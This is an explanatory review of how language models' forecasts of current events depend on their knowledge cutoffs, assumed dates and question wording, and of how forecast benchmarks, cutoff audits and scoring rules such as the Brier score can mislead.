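# How language models' forecasts of current events depend on their knowledge cutoff and on the wording of the question

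## Knowledge cutoffs, forecasts and how forecasts are scored

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, which the developer collects up to some date. The developer trains the model on this text (pretraining), adjusts its behaviour (post-training) and then releases it. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes pretraining its recent Claude models on large, diverse datasets and then post-training them to be effective assistants. After release, most developers leave the model unchanged as new events occur.

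A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. Developers report a cutoff for each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which came out on 1 September 2026, has a cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic defines the cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", so the model may have patchy knowledge of later months. The *effective cutoff*, the date up to which a model actually shows knowledge of a subject, can differ from the reported cutoff and vary between subjects.

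A model may remember the answer to a question about an event that happened before its cutoff. If the event came later, the model has to forecast the answer, unless someone gives it the news. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, wrote separate instructions for the two tasks. For 1,300 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, that had resolved between January 2023 and January 2025, they told four models to use any genuine memory of the event, support it with details such as dates or scores, and admit when they had none. For 1,350 questions that were still open, they asked only for probabilities and a short rationale.

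Models were imprecise even about events they remembered. One correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but got the date of the ceremony wrong by a week. When a model recalled the ten most similar past questions well, its forecasts on an open question tended to be closer to the market price. This is only a correlation (heavy coverage of a subject in the training text could produce both), but it suggests that knowledge from before the cutoff still matters for questions about later events.

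A *post-cutoff question* is one whose answer became known only after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the same question can be post-cutoff for an older model but not for a newer one. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a study of nine models on 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, uses each model's own reported cutoff as the dividing line.

### One question, three ways to move the answer

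In the first days of December 2026, for example, it was still unclear whether the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, would raise interest rates at its meeting of 8–9 December. Someone who asks a model about this can vary the model's knowledge (by choosing a different model), the text it is given, and the wording of the question.

The choice of model matters because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both have reported cutoffs before the Fed's 16 September rate rise. The Fed's rate-setting committee voted 12–0 that day to lift its target range to 3.75–4.00%, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Decision Nears as Markets Price a Hold and December Hike* (2026). Without newer information, either model would have to estimate the current range before forecasting future rates. A model trained on text through October would start from the correct range.

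*Retrieval*, giving a model news articles or search results to read before it answers, can fill that gap. OpenAI lists web search as a separate tool for GPT-6 Astra, so whoever runs the model decides whether to supply it. The forecast can then depend a good deal on which articles the search returns. *Reuters Poll Finds All 100 Economists Expect December Fed Rate Increase* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that all 100 economists polled in October forecast a December increase, up from fewer than half in September. A model given only the September poll could reasonably assign a much lower probability to an increase than one given the October poll.

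Forecasts can also depend on how a question is worded. EconoTimes' *Market Pricing Gives December Fed Hike Scenario 77% Probability* (2026) reports that on 9 November traders put 77% on a quarter-point rise and 23% on no change. A forecaster who agreed with them should answer 77% to "Will the Fed raise rates?" and 23% to "Will the Fed leave rates alone?" Small changes in wording can also change what the question means. By 4 December traders put 94.6% on a quarter-point rise and 5.4% on a half-point rise, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026), so a forecast should have been near 100% for "raise rates" and near 95% for "raise rates by a quarter point". A forecast should move when the meaning changes, but it is worrying if it moves only because the question is in the negative or because the instructions tell the model to think like a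 cautious analyst.

Forecasts are also harder to interpret when they use *likelihood words*, which are words or phrases that express a probability without a number. For example, the headline of International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026) also called another rise, in early 2027, "likely". A model that reads the headline has to interpret "likely" as some probability, and a user who asks the model for a verdict in words has to interpret its answer in the same way.

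All the percentages above come from economists and traders. They show how far a sensible answer should move, but it takes experiments to find out how far a model's answer does move. The separate effects of cutoff and wording on a model's probability are hard to isolate. Models with later cutoffs are mostly newer and tend to reason better too, so a better score may not come from more recent knowledge. The effect of wording is hard to measure because a model can give different probabilities when asked exactly the same question twice. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* averages three runs of every question for reliability.

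### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. For $N$ questions it is

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2=0.64$ if it does not. Always saying 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, and Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, treat 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast.

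A slightly better-informed strategy is the *base-rate forecast*: the same probability for every question, equal to the share of questions in the set that resolve Yes. Call that share $r$. A fraction $r$ of the questions then scores $(1-r)^2$ and the rest score $r^2$, which gives an average of

$$r(1-r)^2+(1-r)r^2=r(1-r).$$

A forecaster who knows only the base rate, and gives it as the probability for every question, gets a Brier score of 0.25 when half the questions resolve Yes, 0.21 when 30% do, and 0.0475 when 5% do. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. If half the questions from before a model's cutoff resolve Yes but only 30% of those from after it do, this forecaster would seem to improve from 0.25 to 0.21 after the cutoff.

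Averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also be misleading. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions at even odds and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the even-odds questions averages 0.125. Another has no skill on the rare events but cuts the even-odds score from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster's average is lower, and therefore better, at about 0.10, although perfect foresight about rare events might well be more useful to someone who has to plan for them.

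What does a wrong probability cost? If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The first term is chance, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for forecasting $p$ when the true probability is $q$, and it is zero only when $p=q$. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating an honest belief, which is why the Brier score is called a *proper* scoring rule. Because the penalty is squared, small errors add little to the score. An error of 0.05 adds 0.0025, while an error of 0.2 adds 0.04. A change of wording can therefore shift every forecast by five percentage points and hardly affect the Brier score.

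These are averages, and on any single question luck far outweighs them. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, illustrates this with a die. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but when a six comes up, a forecaster who said 1 gets the better score. If events have a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.6 will beat the correct one in three cases out of ten, and the expected difference in score is just 0.01. It takes about 340 independent questions for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors. Real questions are often not independent, since one election or recession can settle dozens of them at once.

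### Calibration and consistency

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance is well calibrated if seven of them happen and overconfident if only four do. Testers sort forecasts into bins by probability (near 10%, near 20% and so on) and compare each bin's probability with its share of Yes outcomes.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Paleka and colleagues describe a papal election with 100 cardinals and one question about each. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred becomes pope, but it doesn't help predict which one. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the cardinals given a 10% chance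 win and none of those given 0.5% do. The informed forecaster still gets a better (lower) Brier score, though not by much, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform forecast.

Calibration and the Brier score can be calculated only once outcomes are known. A *consistency check* can be run earlier, because it tests whether forecasts on logically related questions obey the rules of probability. A model that gives a 77% chance of a rate rise in December and a 35% chance of no rise fails the check, since the two should add up to 100%. Such checks are therefore well suited to studying the effects of wording. Levy notes that they work on questions that have not yet resolved, but that forecasters can game them. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass the rate-rise check, even though its forecasts would carry no information.

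### Backtests and live tests

A *live test* uses questions that nobody can answer when the forecast is made. The testers collect the forecasts and score each one once its outcome is known, which can take years for a question about the next presidential election. This is how people have usually tested human forecasters.

In a *backtest*, testers ask a model to forecast events whose outcomes they already know. Knowledge cutoffs make this possible. A model whose training text stops before an election has, in principle, no information about the result, unlike a person who remembers it. Testers can ask the model hundreds of questions about past events and score the answers the same day.

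The weak point of testing forecasts on past events is *leakage*, which occurs when information about the outcome reaches a forecaster that is not supposed to have it. A model may know about events after its reported cutoff. Paleka and colleagues call reported cutoffs a guideline more than a guarantee, and Karger and colleagues warn that post-training can add knowledge of later events. Unrestricted internet access also causes leakage, and limiting search results by date only partly prevents it. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. Pages change after their stated publication date, and search engines rank old pages by what people now find important.

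A backtest uses questions whose answers are already known, so the choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visit from a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 knows whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody could be sure of a "no" until 2040. Similarly, a tester in 2025 might use the old question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knew the year of the test could rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. In a question set that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way and could be answered without forecasting.

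Questions that testers write from news reports after the events have a different flaw, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such set includes a question nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024.

Live tests prevent leakage of the outcome because they ask about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, built by Karger and colleagues, releases 1,000 questions every two weeks and gives the teams running models 24 hours to return their forecasts. Some questions resolve after seven days and others after ten years. Few models are still current when the later questions resolve. A 90-day question put to Claude Fable 5.1 on the day of its release would have resolved on 30 November 2026, and by then Anthropic was selling a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, which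 is listed in its *Models overview*.

To get earlier results, ForecastBench scores forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the human crowd's forecast of the previous day. Bhaskara and colleagues used market prices in the same way for their open questions. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it measures agreement with other forecasters. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that looked up and repeated the crowd's forecast would score almost perfectly.

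## Where a model's knowledge ends and what date it assumes

A developer reports one cutoff for a whole model, but the training text comes from many sources of different ages. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) therefore define a model's effective cutoff for a given source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. They give the example of someone who asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realising that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

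### Which version of a page a model has learned

Their method needs texts that exist in many dated versions. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how predictable each version was to a given model, using a quantity called *perplexity*:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

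Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th fragment of the text and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding fragments. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments each time. Text that appeared often in training has a low perplexity. The article on Liverpool changes a little from month to month, so a model trained on the March 2020 version should have a lower perplexity on that version than on those from 2017 or 2022.

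For each month, Cheng and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexities and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They ran a similar test on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. News articles accumulate instead of changing, so the sign of a cutoff in news is a rise in perplexity after the training text ends.

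The method gives the right date for Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo. These three families of models were trained on a public collection that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and their perplexity is lowest for that month. Surprisingly, RedPajama's perplexity is lowest for mid-2019, even though its training data include a Wikipedia copy from 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where even a 2023 snapshot contains copies of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016. Developers try to delete duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The model was therefore trained on many copies of the old articles and few of the new ones.

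A minimum in 2019 means that where old and new versions disagree, RedPajama gives more weight to the old one, though it may still have learned facts from 2022. A model may therefore start a forecast from an outdated interest rate or officeholder even though the current one was in its training text. The method requires the model's probability for every fragment, which rules out most commercial models.

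### Quizzing models on dated news

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) requires only a model's answers. The researchers gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected by hand 1,713 whose answers nobody could have given before the event. A suitable question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare). A question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 is useless, because a model can answer it without having read any news from that year.

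Each model answers all the questions, about seven for every week, and has instructions to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. Another language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the reference answer. Pęzik and colleagues put the grades in order of the events' dates and look for sudden drops. Their algorithm cuts the timeline into stretches so as to minimise

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} C(\text{stretch}_j)+\beta m$$

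where $m$ is the number of cuts. The cost $C$ is small when the grades within a stretch are similar. More cuts always make the stretches more uniform, so the penalty $\beta$ for each cut keeps the algorithm from reacting to every wobble. Nothing limits it to a single cut, and a model can therefore have several partial cutoffs.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drops found by Pęzik and colleagues |
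|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| GPT-4o (Aug 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |

Grok-4 comes close to the expected pattern. Its average grade stays near 1.7 until late 2024, and then its refusals climb from 6.5% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade falls in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, loses most of its knowledge of the news ten months before its reported cutoff.

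Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two-step declines reflect stages of training, in which a developer trains a model on text up to, for example, early 2023 and later adds a smaller amount of newer text. But eleven of the models in their results, from nine different developers, have their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that nine companies all finished their main data collection in the same fortnight. The drops probably have a shared cause. The questions may get harder at that point, or the public web may contain less about later events. The final drops differ from model to model and are better evidence of where each model's knowledge ends.

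### Current models, and two audits that seem to disagree

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions for each month up to September 2026, about the economies and markets of China and the United States. To check whether later questions were harder, Li, Wan and colleagues gave the same questions to older models that could not have learned the answers. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points between the first and last four months of its test period, while the older models' accuracy fell by only 4 points, so harder questions explain little of the decline.

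Li and colleagues estimate each model's cutoff by fitting a three-part line to its monthly accuracy, with a high plateau, a steady decline and a low plateau. They report the first month of the low plateau as the cutoff. This is June 2026 for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, two months after Astra's official date of 30 April and four months after Sol's. The estimates for Gemini 3.8 Flash (March 2026) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (June 2026) match their official dates.

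Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, found nearly the opposite. Jia gave models only a date, asked 20 times what the market outcome had been, and counted the last month with a recall rate above 0.1 as the end of a model's recall. Of seven models with official cutoffs, five had recall that ended three to eight months early. GPT-5.5's recall, for example, ended in June 2025, while its official cutoff was December 2025. One model's recall ended at its official cutoff, and another's ended a month after.

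Most of this disagreement probably comes from definitions. Li and colleagues mark the end of the decline, and declines can be long. Claude Haiku 5.5's begins in October 2025 and lasts eight months. During a decline, a model has knowledge of only some of a month's events, so any single cutoff date is partly a convention. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both audits. Jia's date for it is four months before the official cutoff of February 2025, while Li and colleagues' date matches the official one. But when Li and colleagues repeated their analysis on random resamples of the questions, the date ranged from July 2024 to April 2025, which covers both results.

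The subject of the questions can matter even more than the definition. Li and colleagues put Claude Haiku 5.5's cutoff at March 2026 for market price movements, June for industry news and August for economic data and policy, though the August date is at the edge of what their data can show. The gap is larger for Llama 3.3 70B. Meta reports a cutoff of December 2023, and the last drop that Pęzik and colleagues found is in September 2023. But when Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the model on monthly economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Exact monthly figures presumably appear in far fewer texts than headline news does. For forecasting interest rates with this model, the 2021 date is a better guide than the official one.

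Asking a model what it knows is a poor substitute for an audit. Qian and colleagues had models pick the right value from a list and, separately, state whether they knew it. GPT-5 picked the right value 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38% of the values. Among those it claimed not to know, it got 61% right, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. GPT-6 Astra denies knowing answers even more often. On questions from January to September 2026, Li and colleagues found that it was right 54% of the time when it had to choose one of four answers. When they added an "I don't know" option, it chose that 96% of the time. A quiz that invites "I don't know", as LLMLagBench does, could therefore date such a model's knowledge much too early.

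### How later news gets in

For a backtest, a reported cutoff that is too early is more dangerous than one that is too late. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that web crawling ran to about May 2026 and that some data were collected as late as 6 August, over three months after the official cutoff. OpenAI does not specify what the August data contain, but they may well come from the later stages of training, which use material such as examples written by professionals and users' conversations. Paleka and colleagues point out that a developer's cutoff may cover only pretraining, in which case people's later ratings of the model's answers can expose it to a little news from after the cutoff.

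A model can also receive news without being trained on it. Most chatbots have a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt from Anthropic's Claude.ai which stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. An operator can change the system prompt at any time, so even a model's release date is a firm limit only on what the model itself contains.

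Paleka and colleagues' best-known example concerns GPT-4o, whose reported knowledge cutoff is October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt stating that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November 2023, at a summit in San Francisco. The date had become public only on 8 November, after the model's reported cutoff.

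This looks like hidden knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues note that they cannot confirm it. The press was already discussing a possible visit by Xi in October 2023, so the model may have guessed the most likely date. The LLMLagBench result for GPT-4o, a single drop at the end of October 2023, can't show whether the model knew or guessed, because it refused 99% of the questions after that point. A better test would use an unexpected event, such as a sudden death or an accident. The example still shows that one sentence about the cutoff can turn a denial into a confident answer, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it doesn't know.

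### What year a model takes it to be

A model has no clock, so unless someone gives it the date, it has to infer one from its training and may be wrong by a year or more. This is one reason chatbots sometimes deny recent events.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the assumed year in two ways. One was simply to ask for it, in ten different wordings. The other used verb tense. If a model has to continue "In 1960 there", the next word is likely to be "was"; for a year well in the future it is more likely to be "will". The year implied by tense is the first one for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were".

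In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the tense year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.71 years for the same models. The comparison is a little unfair because the perplexity method is meant to find the version of Wikipedia that dominates the training text, which can be years older than the newest text.

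The year that a model gives as the current year comes from post-training. After pretraining, OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. After the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to all the years in the post-training examples, the model answered 2223.

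They also tried the obvious remedy, a system prompt of the form "The current year is 2041", with every year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases and the tense year in only 1.7%. These striking figures come from one version of OLMo2-1B that had received extra training with a dated system prompt, and other models vary a great deal:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Tense year matches the prompt |
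|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, extra training | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-1B, ordinary training | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 1.7%, or 6 of the 351 years, also makes the problem look worse than it is for forecasting. OLMo2-1B's tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt, so all six matches must come from those 12 years. Within that range the tense year matched the prompt about half the time, although one or two matches would have occurred even if the model had ignored the prompt. For forecasting, the model needs to accept 2026 instead of 2023, but it doesn't need to accept 1900 or 2250. The experiments also didn't test forecasts. A model whose verb tenses imply 2023 may still reason correctly from a date in its instructions, and may use that date to work out how much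 time is left.

A different problem arises when a question names a month but no year. Most people would take "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" to mean last December, for which the answer is no. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, answers "Yes". It also answers that mammoths were still alive in December, and that the ruler of Germany on 7 December was Adolf Hitler. The last answer seems to depend on the day. When asked whether Germany's rulers on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gives "yes" a probability of about 100%, but only 20% for 12 December. The attack on Pearl Harbor took place on 7 December 1941, so the model may be filling in the missing year from the most famous event on that date.

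GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) have shown the same behavior, but only in informal trials with a handful of questions, and these models are now old. The trials also used questions about the past. "Will the Fed raise rates in December?" is at least about the future, but the model must still work out which December comes next unless the question includes the year, which is easy to add.

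### What a wrong date does to a forecast

The assumed date matters most for questions with a deadline. As an illustration, take an event that has a 5% chance of happening in any given month, has not happened yet, and has a deadline of 31 December. A model that believes it is 1 January sees twelve months ahead and should answer

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 0.46,$$

or 46%. A model that knows it is 1 December should answer 5%. Both have the same view of the event and both calculate correctly. If the true probability is 5%, the wrong date still raises the expected Brier score from 0.0475 to about 0.215, which is not much better than always saying 50%.

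A milder mistake is probably more common. A model with a cutoff at the end of June might assume that the current date is 1 July. It would then answer 26%, as if six months remained.

Telling this model that it is 1 December may not be enough to lower its forecast to 5%. Suppose the question is whether the event will happen at any time in the calendar year, and the model has information only up to the end of June, when the event had not yet happened. Unless the question or other information shows that the event still has not happened, 26% remains the right answer, because the event may have happened between July and November.

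## Forecast accuracy before and after the cutoff

A model's accuracy should drop suddenly at its knowledge cutoff, because its training text doesn't report how later events turned out. It should then decline gradually over the following months, as the prices, officeholders and alliances in that text go out of date. Only the gradual decline makes the model worse at forecasting, since real forecasts are about events that haven't happened yet. The sudden drop matters mainly because it means that backtests on events before the cutoff overstate the model's forecasting ability.

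To test whether forecasts become less accurate after the knowledge cutoff, researchers ask models about past events, without giving them search results or articles, and compare scores for events before and after the cutoff.

### Five years of questions from the news

For *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) built Daily Oracle, a set of questions based on daily news. For each day, they took six articles from outlets such as CNN, Forbes and NPR. A language model wrote four questions from each article: two true/false questions (one with the answer yes, one with the answer no) and two with four options. A model then scored the questions on seven criteria, such as whether anyone could have known the answer before the article came out, and they kept only those with at least 13 of 14 points. The results cover 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

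Over that period, the average accuracy of eight models fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on four-option questions, or by about 14 and 7 percentage points. Dai and colleagues report these falls as 21.55% and 11.33%, relative to the starting accuracy. All eight models are now old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

Refusals explain part of the fall in accuracy, because Dai and colleagues counted it as a wrong answer when a model declined to predict the future. Two Mistral models refused so often that their true/false accuracy in 2024 was 36% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The yearly average falls from 64.4% in 2020 to 52.5% in 2024 with these models included, and from 66.7% to 57.2% without them.

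The average also mixes models with different cutoffs. The four-option results for three of them are more informative:

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Sep 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4 | Apr 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |

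Each model's largest one-year drop in accuracy came around its own cutoff. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell 6 points between 2021 and 2022, GPT-4's fell 10 between 2022 and 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell nearly 8 between 2023 and 2024. Harder questions don't explain this pattern well, because they should lower all three models' accuracy in the same year. GPT-3.5 serves as a rough control from 2022 onwards, since every question after that point was past its cutoff. Its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points between 2022 and 2024, while GPT-4's fell by 15.

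The true/false questions show this much less clearly. Of these three models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet has its largest drop in true/false accuracy at its cutoff, and GPT-4 did about as well in 2023 as in 2022. Two small models with known cutoffs, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, show the pattern faintly or not at all, perhaps because they memorise less news.

The questions may also have changed over time. Accuracy starts to fall faster around September 2021 for all the models. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because many training collections contain more text from before that date. But September 2021 is also the cutoff of GPT-3.5, which screened most of the questions, so the screening may have worked differently for events covered by its training data. When Dai and colleagues gave models the article containing the answer, accuracy came close to 90% but still declined over time for most of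 them. They attribute this decline to outdated representations inside the models, but slightly harder or less clearly written questions in later years would have the same effect.

### What the choice of questions gives away

Paleka and colleagues doubt that Daily Oracle measures forecasting at all. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any articles. It reached up to 80% accuracy on four-option questions, where random guessing would get 25%. (Their main text gives the 80% figure for yes/no questions, but the appendix describing the experiment gives it for four-option questions.) DeBERTa's top accuracy was higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in its best year in the table above, though the test questions were different. DeBERTa had no information about the events, so it must have used hints in the wording, such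 as wrong options that sound less natural than the right one.

When Paleka and colleagues wrote new questions by the same procedure, with a newer model and better instructions, the classifier still got 55% right. On yes/no questions from forecasting sites, where guessing gets 50% right, it got 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold.

Another problem is that news reports are biased towards things that happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in Daily Oracle are so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand, though they call this judgement subjective. Dai and colleagues wrote a "no" question for every "yes" question, which balances the answers but doesn't make the questions more natural. Writing questions from the news also misses some natural ones. If a company closes early in 2025, a forecaster in 2024 could sensibly have asked about its revenue in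 the third quarter of 2025 (the answer is zero), but someone who writes questions from the news of late 2025 is unlikely to think of it.

Questions that people asked in advance can also give away their answers, as the question about Queen Elizabeth's 100th birthday did. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in a 2025 benchmark by Tao and colleagues were trivial for this reason, compared with 3.8% in Halawi and colleagues' set. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

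Hints in the wording that are equally common before and after the cutoff raise both scores and probably shrink the drop in accuracy, since a model can work out the answer from the wording instead of relying on its training data. Uneven hints are worse, because they can create a drop or hide one. In a collection of resolved questions, the most recent ones, which are also the post-cutoff ones, are the most likely to be affected. A question that opened a month before the data were collected can be in the set only if it resolved within that month, and if its deadline was years away, such an early resolution usually means the event happened.

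### A test with 3,000 betting questions

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) introduce a benchmark called Resolved Market Forecasting. They drew 3,000 yes/no questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, where people bet money on the outcomes. About half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved on or after 30 June 2025. They gave six models only the question and asked for a probability.

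| Model | Cutoff given in the study | Brier score, earlier questions | Brier score, later questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Mar 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 | −0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jul 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 | −0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Jan 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 | −0.031 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Aug 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 | −0.019 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Oct 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 | −0.021 |
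| Qwen2.5 7B | Oct 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 | −0.030 |

On the later questions, the base-rate forecast scores 0.216. The four Claude models beat it by 0.024 to 0.033, the larger Qwen model roughly matches it, and the smaller one does worse. The margins are small, but the comparison slightly disadvantages the models because the base-rate forecast uses the actual share of later questions that resolved Yes (about 32%, if fewer than half did), which no real forecaster could have known in advance.

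Newer models did no better than older ones. Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009 on the questions both answered. Scores varied much more by subject. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports.

All six models scored better on questions from after the cutoff, though they should have done worse without memorized answers to draw on. When Li, Li and Cong widened the excluded period around the cutoff from 0 to 360 days, the score on these questions stayed between 0.180 and 0.195. They conclude that whether a question falls before or after the cutoff has almost no effect on the overall score.

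There are two problems with this conclusion. The first is that the "post-cutoff" period starts too early. Li, Li and Cong set its boundary with the earliest Claude cutoff in mind, but a period that is post-cutoff for all four models has to start after the latest one. By their own dates, three of the four Claude models have cutoffs later than 30 June 2025. (The dates themselves are uncertain. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, gives May 2025 for Opus 4.6 instead of August, possibly because one date marks the end of reliable knowledge and the other the end of the training data.)

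The error matters only for Sonnet 4.6, for which 488 of the 1,152 later questions (42%) resolved before its cutoff. That was true of only 51 of 1,501 for Opus 4.6 and a handful for Sonnet 4.5. If memory had helped with those 488 questions, Sonnet 4.6 should have beaten Sonnet 4.5, for which almost all of them were new. It scored 0.004 worse, with a 95% interval from 0.004 better to 0.011 worse. So the mislabelling doesn't seem to have made Sonnet 4.6 look better than it is, and it doesn't affect the result for Opus 4.1, the best of the six models.

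The second, more serious problem is that the later questions were probably easier. Both Qwen models have a cutoff of October 2023, so Li, Li and Cong treat both periods as post-cutoff for them. Yet their scores improved by 0.026 on average, slightly more than the Claude models' 0.022, and memory can't explain that improvement. The sample goes back to 2021, so the Qwen models may have known some of the earliest answers. If so, their earlier scores were better than they would otherwise have been, and the questions got easier by even more than 0.026. The base-rate forecast also improved, from 0.233 to about 0.215, because a smaller share of the later questions resolved Yes.

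After allowing for easier questions, the Claude models lost perhaps 0.004 relative to the Qwen models, with an uncertainty several times larger. For Opus 4.1 alone, the change between periods is uncertain by about 0.016 either way. The study therefore gives good reason to rule out a big loss at the cutoff under its conditions, but it can't distinguish a small loss from none.

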